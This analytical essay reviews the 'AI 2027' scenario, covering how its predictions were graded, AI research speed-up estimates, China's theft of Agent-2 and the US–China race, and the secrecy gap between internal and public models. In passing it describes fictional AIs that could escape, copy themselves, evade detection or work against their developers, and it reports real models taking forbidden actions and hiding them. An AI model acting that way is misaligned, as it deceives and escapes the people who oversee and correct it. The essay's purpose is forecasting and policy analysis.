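Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grading of the 2025 predictions in February 2026. They converted each result into a pace, meaning the speed of real progress since April 2025 relative to progress in the scenario. At a pace of 100%, events are on schedule, and at 50% they take twice as long. For example, OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise from $300 billion to $500 billion, while the leading company in the scenario takes about two, which gives a pace of about 33%. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated 44%, but over so short a period a few weeks can make that much difference.

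Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 predictions, 7 of which concern computing power. A plain average over all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. But this gives computing power almost half of the weight, so they first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method, and they settled on "roughly 65%".

The AI Futures Project's reason, given in a footnote, is that it is less uncertain about how much computing power there will be than about how capable the resulting AI will be. There is a precedent for this worry in earlier forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, which Scott Alexander reviewed in a retrospective quoted by a reader of the grading. The forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But they put algorithmic progress at 30% a year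 when the real figure was about 200%, and that made the overall estimate wrong.

Dividing the time that passes in the scenario by the pace gives the time the same events would take in reality. At a pace of 0.65, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become about 32 months, which leads to December 2027. The 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the story, become about 51 months, which leads to June 2029. This agrees with Lifland and Kokotajlo, who have the takeoff running from late 2027 to mid-2029 at this pace.

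In July 2026 they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. The table below shows how far these figures move the dates.

| Pace | Start of 2027 in the story | Superhuman coder (March 2027) | Superintelligence (end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
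| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |

The choice of starting point explains an apparent contradiction between the authors' posts. In August they wrote that a pace of 75% would bring an "automated coder" in mid-2027, and their formula counts from January 2027. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using for coding. This is slightly less demanding than the story's superhuman coder, so an earlier date is defensible. But AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the automated coder in 2028 at a pace of 65%, which fits a count from March 2027 better than one from January. At that pace, the two months between January and March in the story become about three in reality, enough to move the milestone from 2027 to 2028.

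The larger problem is the assumption that the pace will stay constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect investment in chips and the hiring of researchers to grow more slowly. When they allow for this in their newer model, the takeoff at the 65% pace moves to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The takeoff itself also need not stretch in proportion, since the authors think it could run up to about five times faster or slower than in the scenario. The pace in 2025 is reasonable evidence about when automated coding will arrive, but weak evidence about what would happen afterwards.

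### How much faster AI makes AI research

The most important prediction for 2026 is also the hardest to check. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI or Anthropic would be improving its algorithms without AI, but people can estimate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. The estimates in the August update disagree widely:

- A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks these numbers are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.
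- Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for all the human work in AI research, including the parts that are not coding.
- Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026.
- Kokotajlo's own median is 2x.

The scenario's progress multiplier covers the whole research process, so none of these numbers measures it. As a rough illustration, if coding takes up half of a research cycle and AI speeds up nothing else, a coding uplift of 2x would make the cycle 1.33 times as fast, and the METR study's highest figure would make it 1.09 times as fast. Coding would have to go three times as fast to reach the scenario's 1.5x. On these assumptions, the prediction for early 2026 comes true only if Anthropic's employees are judging their own uplift fairly accurately. AI may also help with choosing and running experiments, which would raise the total.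 A multiplier somewhat below 1.5 fits most of the estimates better than one above 1.5.

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave their lowest mark, a pace of about 17%, to the prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research. The mark is low partly because they revised their starting estimate. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because the scenario was written before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. For example, a forecaster might estimate that AI makes research 1.10 times as fast in April, predict 1.20 by December, and later conclude that the true figures were 1.00 and 1.11. The actual gain of 0.11 is slightly larger than the predicted 0.10, but measured from the original estimate of 1.10, the gain is only 0.01, a tenth of what she predicted.

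The authors' estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original one for April, so a delay of eight or nine months describes the error better than a pace 17% as fast as the scenario's, which would put the arrival of the superhuman coder in 2036. Still, they had overestimated the effect that the rest of the story depends on, and did so at its very start.

Anthropic's surveys suggest that the effect has since grown quickly. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x with a model from September 2025 to 4x with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026. The project tracks uplift minus 1, the extra work that AI makes possible, which rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, or more than three and a half doublings. The surveys differ, however, since the earlier figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code and the later one is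 a geometric mean. Kokotajlo also allows for Mythos being unusually strong for its date and for colleagues' more cautious views, and assumes a slower rate of one doubling every five months.

He thinks an automated coder would mean an uplift of about 20x. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives a simple forecast of May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.2x, the same calculation would give May 2029, so the large gap between the METR study and Kokotajlo's guess about current uplift changes the forecast by only a year. The doubling time matters more. If uplift stopped growing exponentially, the forecast would no longer hold, whatever its starting point.

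METR's measurements of task length are more objective but less complete. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, said that in the latest measurement the best model succeeded about half the time on 14-hour tasks. If this length doubled every four months from early 2026, it would reach about 130 hours by March 2027, a little over three working weeks. The scenario requires models to complete tasks of several years by then, with a higher success rate, so growth would have to accelerate sharply.

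It will be hard to tell from METR's current test whether it does, because METR has too few tasks longer than 16 hours and considers measurements above that length unreliable. Filan also points out that METR times only the people who succeed, so a problem that one programmer in ten thousand can solve counts as a one-hour task if that programmer solves it in an hour. Lifland adds that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an AI has to be before it can take over all coding. Because of these problems, the project began using uplift and revenue alongside task length in August. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. However, they are not fully independent, since the same people chose the inputs for each and used the same model.

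The August update also reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put the research taste of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with that of expert humans, at least on tasks where a computer can check the answer. In the scenario, Agent-2's research taste in January 2027 is only as good as that of a below-average OpenBrain scientist. If the result holds up, reality would be ahead of the scenario on this skill, but choosing well among checkable options is much easier than deciding what a company should study for the next six months.

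### How far to trust the marks

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions and had considerable discretion in how to do it. Some of their choices counted against them. In February, for example, they could have used the plain average of 75% or the median of 84% as a more flattering headline figure. They also published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and its result.

Other choices are more debatable, such as comparing METR's measurements with two different curves. Progress ran at 66% of the predicted pace when compared with the curve in the faulty graph that titotal had criticised, and at 104% when compared with a typical run of their model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The 104% figure is a fair test of the model, but forecasters should normally be held responsible for what they showed their readers, which the 66% figure fairly tests.

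The rise from 65% in February to 70–90% in August does not by itself show that progress has sped up, because they also changed what they counted. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025, because they considered these old. They split their estimate of research speed-up into one for public models and one for internal models, and left out DeepCent's computing power for lack of data. They disclosed these changes in the post, and it is sensible to stop grading a date that has passed, but dropping one of the worst misses tends to raise the average.

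The verdict that most qualitative predictions are "on pace" is the weakest part of the grading. Several of these statements were already true in April 2025, and the authors admit that their description of how companies train a model to follow a Spec was "an easy one". They concede some errors. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months in the story, but they put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. They also call the mid-2026 chapter, on China's response, more of a miss. A commenter on the grading observed that claims about whether a model is aligned cannot be graded this way until something goes seriously wrong.

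*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside comparison from about October 2025, found that the scenario's mid-2025 predictions were largely correct and that reality was roughly one month behind. Falling one month behind in six means a pace of 83%. At 65%, the delay would have been about two months. This early in the scenario, a one-month difference was enough to separate an apparent success from a noticeable lag.

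The tracker from Hamburg has a wider scope. In April 2026 it listed 27 of its 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 13 as "emerging", 9 as not yet testable and 4 as behind. But its author writes that most of the capability predictions are running behind, so some delayed predictions are probably labelled "emerging". The tracker's author also describes the 51% as "directionally in line" with the scenario authors' 65%. However, the 51% is a share of predictions and the 65% is a speed, so one could rise while the other fell. The tracker also uses the scenario authors' grading to calibrate its own, which makes it a less independent check than it looks.

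The tracker claims that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Whether this was early depends on which passage of the scenario it is compared with. The tracker compares it with Agent-2 and concludes that it happened about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares it with a sentence about Agent-1, which is already a good hacker in late 2025 as a side effect of learning to code. By that comparison, Mythos was a few months late. FutureSearch also notes that Mythos has not reached the level of Agent-2, which could break into servers, copy itself and evade detection on its own.

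FutureSearch has the same difficulty when it compares the American government's blacklisting of Anthropic in February 2026 with a passage in which OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. Both involve safety and disloyalty, but a government punishing a company differs from a company removing its staff. In a story this detailed, a willing reader can find a parallel for almost any news. The dated numbers are a better test, and by that test the world has moved in the predicted direction at roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the predicted speed.

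### How the authors' forecasts have moved

The authors moved their forecasts later during 2025, then part of the way back. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April they moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The length of task AI could complete, as measured by METR, was doubling about every four months instead of the five and a half they had assumed, and coding agents had become much more useful. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the length of task an automated coder must handle from three years to one. FutureSearch, the most cautious of the original forecasters, moved its date for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031, also in April. The August update moved the authors' dates slightly earlier again, but made clear that they now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible,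 with no government slowing it down, so the dates are too early for anyone who expects such a slowdown.

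## The theft of Agent-2 and the race with China

In *AI 2027*, American leaders keep AI development at full speed mainly because a Chinese rival is close behind. China has far fewer chips, but it gets that close by pooling them and stealing the weights of Agent-2.

### China pools its chips

In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, from smuggled chips, legal imports and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. China's leader had preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies, but he gives in to hawks in the Communist Party and begins to nationalise AI research. Chinese companies first share ideas, then weights, and over the next year their best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go to a single site, the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ),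 which has a giant datacentre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and secure offices and housing.

A country's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to how much compute any one company can use. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that China was using 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024, but only a fifth of that, or 3% of the world total, to develop advanced AI. OpenAI alone had 5%. By August 2027 in the story, DeepCent controls most of China's chips, while American chips remain divided among rival companies. So although the United States has seven times as much compute as China, OpenBrain has only about twice as much as DeepCent.

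| Date in the story | AI compute | DeepCent's lag | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China 12% of the world total | Six months | None given for DeepCent |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent; other US companies together have five times as much | None given, but DeepCent now has OpenBrain's best model | 3x for OpenBrain |
| August 2027 | China 10%, OpenBrain 20%, all US companies 70% | Two months | 10x for DeepCent, 25x for OpenBrain |

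### The theft and what follows

Chinese spies have been passing on OpenBrain's research secrets for years. Stealing the weights is harder, and China's hackers think they can probably do it only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. In mid-2026, China's leaders decide to wait for Agent-2 rather than steal Agent-1. Agent-1 would speed up their research by nearly 50%, but a later model would be worth more if they can still steal it.

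In February 2027, the hackers copy Agent-2 in under two hours with help from insiders. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors OpenBrain's network notices an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House, but too late to stop the theft.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains why such a theft would probably succeed. It uses five security levels from the research organisation RAND, each defined by a class of attacker. A company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of preventing that class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. At the third level, a company can stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. At the fourth, it can stop a routine state operation with about 100 people and up to $10 million, and at the fifth, a top-priority state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. OpenBrain has reached only the third level when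 China attacks. Dean thinks that moving from the third level to the fifth would take about a year, even with the government's full support.

He also assumes that 1% of the employees with access to OpenBrain's main secrets are working for China in 2026, up from 0.5% earlier, a rate he compares with that of the Manhattan Project. About 2,000 employees have such access, so about 20 of them would be spies. Professionals polled at AI security workshops largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Attendees may worry about theft more than most people do, but it is one of the scenario's safer assumptions that a determined state could get past a young company's security.

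After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the company closes many of its datacentres' outside connections. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut the CDZ off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running well on its mixture of chips.

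OpenBrain's research ideas are harder to protect than its weights, because an employee can remember them and pass them on in conversation. Dean estimates that stealing a month's most valuable ideas means moving about a million times less data than stealing the weights, but his own figures, 1 kilobyte for the ideas and 2 terabytes for the weights, make it two billion times less. One spy keeps reporting to Beijing until August, when the government catches him by wiretapping employees.

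By then DeepCent is two months behind. Over those two months, OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 10 to 25, so OpenBrain has made between 20 and 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. If OpenBrain stopped work and DeepCent continued at 10x, DeepCent would catch up in two to five months, or sooner if its multiplier kept rising. This is why a pause looks so damaging in the story.

Both governments prepare for the conflict to escalate. The White House tightens chip export controls and plans, if necessary, to seize other American companies' datacentres for OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The Pentagon draws up plans to bomb Chinese datacentres. Some Chinese officials want to break into an American datacentre, and others want to act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

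### Why chips count for more than researchers

Many readers thought that the scenario underestimated China, which has excellent researchers, strong companies and plenty of electricity. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* replies that compute matters more than any of these. It estimates that export controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and that those companies spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones do. On these estimates, China adds less than a sixth as much compute each year as the United States.

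AI 2027 accepts for the sake of argument that China might come to have two to four times as much research talent as the US. But its takeoff forecast estimates that once AIs do the research, having a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, would speed up progress by only 25 times, because chips for experiments would remain scarce. By that estimate, a fourfold advantage in talent would make little difference. OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which also suggests that more talent would matter little.

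This is convincing for the second half of 2027 in the story, when AIs do most of the research, but less so for the earlier years, when humans still do. The authors estimate that 30 times as many researchers would make progress three times as fast. If every doubling of the workforce helps by the same proportion, four times as many would make it about 1.6 times as fast, which is enough to matter in a race this close. For the earlier years, the authors rely on another argument, that neither country can keep an algorithmic advantage for long, because companies read one another's papers, study one another's models and hire one another's staff, and both countries spy.

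### The treaty that nobody negotiates

In August 2027 China expects to lose the race, so it has good reason to want an arms control treaty. American diplomats consider how a treaty might work. Large datacentres are hard to hide, and nuclear treaties offer a starting point for inspections. But the US government would rather extend its lead, and China's approaches "lead nowhere". In the race ending, China's leader tries again in November and offers large concessions, partly because his safety researchers have frightened him. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

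In both endings, the two countries' AIs eventually negotiate a deal. Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), that the rivalry could very easily have ended in war instead.

Real diplomacy has started earlier than in the story. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. Such talks do not limit what either country's companies can build, but they give the two governments a forum for discussing a limit. In the story, the two governments still have no such forum in August 2027.

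### The race so far

The scenario's estimate of China's total compute has held up well. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. *AI 2027* has China's compute growing from 1.5 million H100 equivalents in mid-2025 to 3 million a year later, or about 2.1 million at the end of 2025 if growth is steady. The match may be partly luck, because the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In September 2026 Epoch AI added that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two years, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports, a difference consistent with large-scale smuggling.

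The post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* objects that the compute forecast practically ignores chips made in China. That is a fair complaint about the forecast's section on production, which concentrates on TSMC and its suppliers, but the story itself includes 2 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in the year to mid-2026. That figure is, if anything, generous, since Huawei was reportedly aiming for only 400,000 Ascend 910 chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

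The prediction that China would centralise its companies looks much weaker. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems in June 2026, all releasing their weights openly. A government that had begun pooling its best research for a secret race would have reason to stop the open releases. In April, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers were not trying to build AGI.

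Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, describes a similar strategy in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He thinks China has accepted being a year or two behind in models for about a decade while it learns to make better chips. In the meantime it hopes to win by putting slightly weaker AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than America does. He writes that the Chinese, with some exceptions, do not really believe in superintelligence. If he is right, the Chinese leader's decision to commit his country to the race in mid-2026 is one of the less realistic parts of the scenario.

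The size of the American lead depends heavily on whether China pools its chips. Alexander estimates that America has a ten-to-one advantage in compute, which he equates to a lead of one to two years. On the same logarithmic scale, OpenBrain's two-to-one advantage over DeepCent would equal about four to seven months (log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3), close to the lag in the story. If China does not pool its chips, its leading company will have far less compute than DeepCent does, and an American company could pause for longer without losing its lead.

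Comparisons of released models can understate the gap between American and Chinese AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, and DeepSeek released R1 only a month after OpenAI's comparable o1. But *AI 2027* points out that OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, so the real gap was longer.

American policy could also narrow the gap. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Selling China the advanced chips then under discussion would reduce the ratio to about two. He estimates that the AI safety laws under debate would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, reducing a tenfold advantage to 9.8-fold. He makes a good case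 that such laws would not lose the United States the race. His calculation does not cover the much larger sacrifice of shutting down the best model for months, which OpenBrain's safety team later wants to do.

In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to steal American AI technology, as Daily Maverick's *The elephant in the room* (2026) reports. The accusation fits the scenario's general picture of constant copying, but it comes from one of the competitors. Such campaigns also differ from a single theft of a model's weights. A company can copy some of a rival model's abilities by training on its answers, without breaking into anything.

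### China as thief and follower

In the scenario, China's AI programme advances mainly by taking what Americans have built. DeepCent never leads, and OpenBrain never needs anything from it. The authors call DeepSeek's work extraordinary and deny that they meant to belittle Chinese researchers. But they say in their reply to critics that "America steals China's" algorithmic advances too, which the scenario leaves out. The scenario portrays China more favourably in the diplomacy, where it is the side that asks to stop.

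Some critics reject the idea of a two-sided race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea may rest on a misreading of China's priorities, and that some of its promoters want government contracts or looser regulation. Part of this criticism is compatible with the scenario, because American officials could fear losing a race that China had barely joined. But the scenario would then need another explanation for why DeepCent is only two months behind.

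The authors' reply also depends on AI speeding up AI research by 2027 or 2028. They concede that China will be in a strong position if this happens in the 2030s, when it may be able to make its own advanced chips. If export controls are weakly enforced, they expect a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critic of export controls makes a related point about Anthropic's *2028* (2026), in which the company argues that America has only a limited time to secure its lead. If AI takes more than a decade to matter, he argues, the controls do less good and more harm, because they push China to build a chip industry that later controls can't affect. If an automated coder arrives in mid-2030, as Lifland forecast in April 2026, the American lead could be nearly gone by then.

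## What the company knows and the public does not

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is running a stolen copy of Agent-2 by March 2027, while OpenBrain's own customers still have nothing better than Agent-1 and a cheaper version of it. OpenBrain has decided not to sell Agent-2 and never sells it in the story.

Before Agent-2, OpenBrain's staff are only a few months ahead of its customers. They use Agent-1 from late 2025, and the public gets it in early 2026. But only about 200 employees and 50 officials, including some Chinese spies, know everything that Agent-2 can do. Of the 200 employees, 140 work on making models more capable and 10 work on alignment. The officials come from the White House, the defence and energy departments, the cybersecurity agency and the AI Safety Institute, and none are from Congress.

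Agent-3 exists by March, and OpenBrain withholds it from the public too. In July it releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper, but still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Agent-4 follows in September, and the public first hears of it in October from the leaked memo.

America's allies know little more than the public. OpenBrain agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it defined deployment as release outside the company, so the agreement does not cover models used only internally. In August the White House gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3. Two months later, foreign governments realise that they were shown "glimpses of obsolete models".

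### Why OpenBrain keeps its models back

OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model is dangerous. Its safety team has found that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The danger is real, but OpenBrain mainly wants to use the model for its own research. Agent-2 is also still improving with more training, so OpenBrain has no particular reason to turn one version into a product. Serving customers would also use up chips. When OpenBrain does release a model, Agent-3-mini, it designs it to run on few chips so that sales do not slow its internal work.

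A footnote in AI 2027 explains that OpenBrain treats the danger of AIs that automate AI research as a reason not to tell the public about them. Safety researchers have long worried about such AIs, mainly because a company could use them internally to move faster than people can follow, which is a reason to tell outsiders early. Keeping a model off the market stops criminals from misusing it but doesn't address the researchers' worry, because the company still uses the model internally. Research is also what the models do best, so people who see only the public products are most out of date about the ability that matters most to the plot.

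After the theft, OpenBrain also has security reasons for secrecy. The company sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will talk, and so loses some of the people most likely to report a problem.

OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because only the executive branch could stop it in time. The White House can also help OpenBrain by cutting red tape, overriding state laws and slowing down its competitors. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that companies would not want the government to find out later that they had been hiding very capable AIs.

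Competition both encourages secrecy and limits it. OpenBrain keeps models secret to stay ahead of its rivals, but it releases Agent-1, Agent-1-mini and Agent-3-mini just as those rivals are catching up. It can hold Agent-2 back for so long only because other American companies are three to nine months behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo see a much smaller gap between real companies, so a real company that withheld its best model for half a year would probably lose customers to one that did not.

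AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that once a company alone has an AI that can speed up research substantially, it has every reason to keep it to itself, so the gap between internal and public models could widen. Both arguments can be right at different times. While AI speeds up research only a little, a company gains more from selling its best model, but at some point the head start becomes worth more than the sales. AI 2027 assumes that OpenBrain reaches this point by January 2027, when its multiplier is 3, but gives no calculation to support that date.

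### What a month of delay hides

The public can fall further behind even if the delay before release stays the same. At a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one month as they would in 25 months without AI help. Computing power still grows at its usual rate. If algorithms and computing power each account for half of normal progress, a one-month delay puts the public behind by (25 + 1) ÷ 2, or 13, months of normal AI progress.

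The multipliers also give the size of the gap over the year, if each one holds until the story gives the next. January to June 2027 then contain 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 10 = 28 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, and July to September contain 10 + 25 + 50 = 85 months. So in the three months between the release of Agent-3-mini and the leak, OpenBrain's algorithms advance by about seven years. If the multipliers were half as large, they would still advance by three and a half years.

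With a gap this large, outsiders cannot check what OpenBrain says about safety. External evaluators get Agent-3-mini a week before release and find that a version retrained on biological weapons data could help amateurs design a bioweapon, but they never test Agent-4. In August the President asks whether the AIs are really on America's side, and OpenBrain assures him that they have been tested extensively and are fully obedient. A month later, OpenBrain's own safety team has evidence that Agent-4 may be misaligned.

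Congress reacts in October with subpoenas, and many members want to stop AI altogether. But AI has sped up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50-fold, so during each month of hearings the company can make progress that would take four years at the normal pace. A small committee of officials and company leaders decides what to do about Agent-4.

Secrecy explains only part of this delay. From July, anyone can use Agent-3-mini, an AI better than most of OpenBrain's staff, and the company has publicly announced that it has AGI. Legislators who see Agent-3-mini and still do nothing in August might not have acted on Agent-3 in April either. Before the leak, they mainly lack evidence that the AI is working against its developers.

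### Real delays in 2025 and 2026

Companies seldom disclose when they began using a model internally, so for most models it is only possible to work out a minimum delay.

| Model | In internal use | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematical olympiad model | By 19 July 2025 | None planned for the following months | Probably months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners only | 42 days |
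| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations first | At least 27 days |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | By 8 September 2026 | None by 7 October 2026 | At least 29 days |
| Agent-3, in the story | From March 2027 | July 2027, as Agent-3-mini | About four months |

Mythos Preview has the clearest dates, because Anthropic gave them in the system card, the safety document published with the model. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use, the first time it had done so for any model. Its staff then used Mythos Preview for six weeks while its latest public risk report covered nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. At the scenario's multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026, six weeks is equivalent to about nine weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress out of public view. At a multiplier of 25, it would be equivalent to nearly three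 years.

These dates do not show whether real delays are shorter than the story's four months. Mythos Preview reached a few partners after 42 days, but the figures for Astra and the Navier–Stokes model are only minimums. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who thought the olympiad model might come out by the end of that year, so the delay could have exceeded five months. Competition gives companies a reason to release sooner, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. But OpenBrain does not begin to withhold models for long periods until January 2027, so the assumption has not yet been properly tested.

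Mythos Preview is the closest parallel so far to Agent-2. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners, to use for defence, because of its hacking ability. Willison, an independent software developer, agreed with this decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

In the scenario, OpenBrain tells the public nothing about Agent-2 after deciding that the model is dangerous. Anthropic, after reaching the same judgment about Mythos Preview, published a full system card, its first for a model that it was not making generally available. OpenAI was quicker still with its unreleased model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, which it had concluded only the night before. A model at this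 level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

These announcements are evidence against the idea that companies keep quiet about dangerous models. They are weaker evidence that a company would disclose its model sabotaging its developers, the kind of secret that matters in the story, because news that a model is a brilliant hacker also advertises the model. But Anthropic also reported rare cases in which its models took actions they had clearly been told not to take and, even more rarely, seemed to hide them.

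Companies have since moved towards restricting particular abilities rather than whole models. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with some safeguards lifted. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. Paying customers were to get the model days after the first organisations did, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but OpenAI at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Such restrictions also block some legitimate security work, but they leave the public much better informed than the release of a weaker model like Agent-3-mini would, because people can try most of what the new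 model does.

It is harder to find out how governments test these models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that Astra had gone through the company's standard testing with the government, but he would not describe the process (Fortune, 2026).

America's allies have had mixed access to frontier AI. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 model releases, notes that companies have sometimes released models late in Europe or not at all. But Britain's AI Security Institute has seen more than the British government does in the scenario. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it and its American counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful requests, so that government testers could look for ways past them.

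### What outsiders can check without the model

OpenAI has repeatedly published mathematics from models that nobody outside the company could use. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to The Decoder, it also said it had no plans to release the model in the coming months. In May 2026 it announced that another model had disproved a nearly 80-year-old conjecture in geometry (OpenAI, 2026). On 8 September it claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. It says it is working to release that model responsibly but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

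A company can have good reasons to publicise a model before selling it, which makes complete secrecy less likely. But the company also chooses what to publicise. OpenAI did say that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which helps readers judge how selective the published results are.

Mathematical results are also unusually easy for outsiders to check. Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, so mathematicians can confirm a theorem without trusting OpenAI or using its model. However, they cannot confirm how the model found the proof. OpenAI said almost every paper came from one prompt to a single AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises people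 to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

Claims about safety resemble the part that Sutherland could not check, because they concern how a model behaves, which a proof in Lean cannot settle. In September OpenAI announced an independent group to advise it on reviewing and sharing mathematical results. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the group would not advise on the pace of the company's internal progress.

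### What disclosure rules would reveal

OpenBrain avoids its promise to Britain by defining "deployment" to exclude internal use. The EU's AI Act has a similar ambiguity. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally.

Other rules address internal use directly. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the risks that remain, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same month that OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in the scenario.

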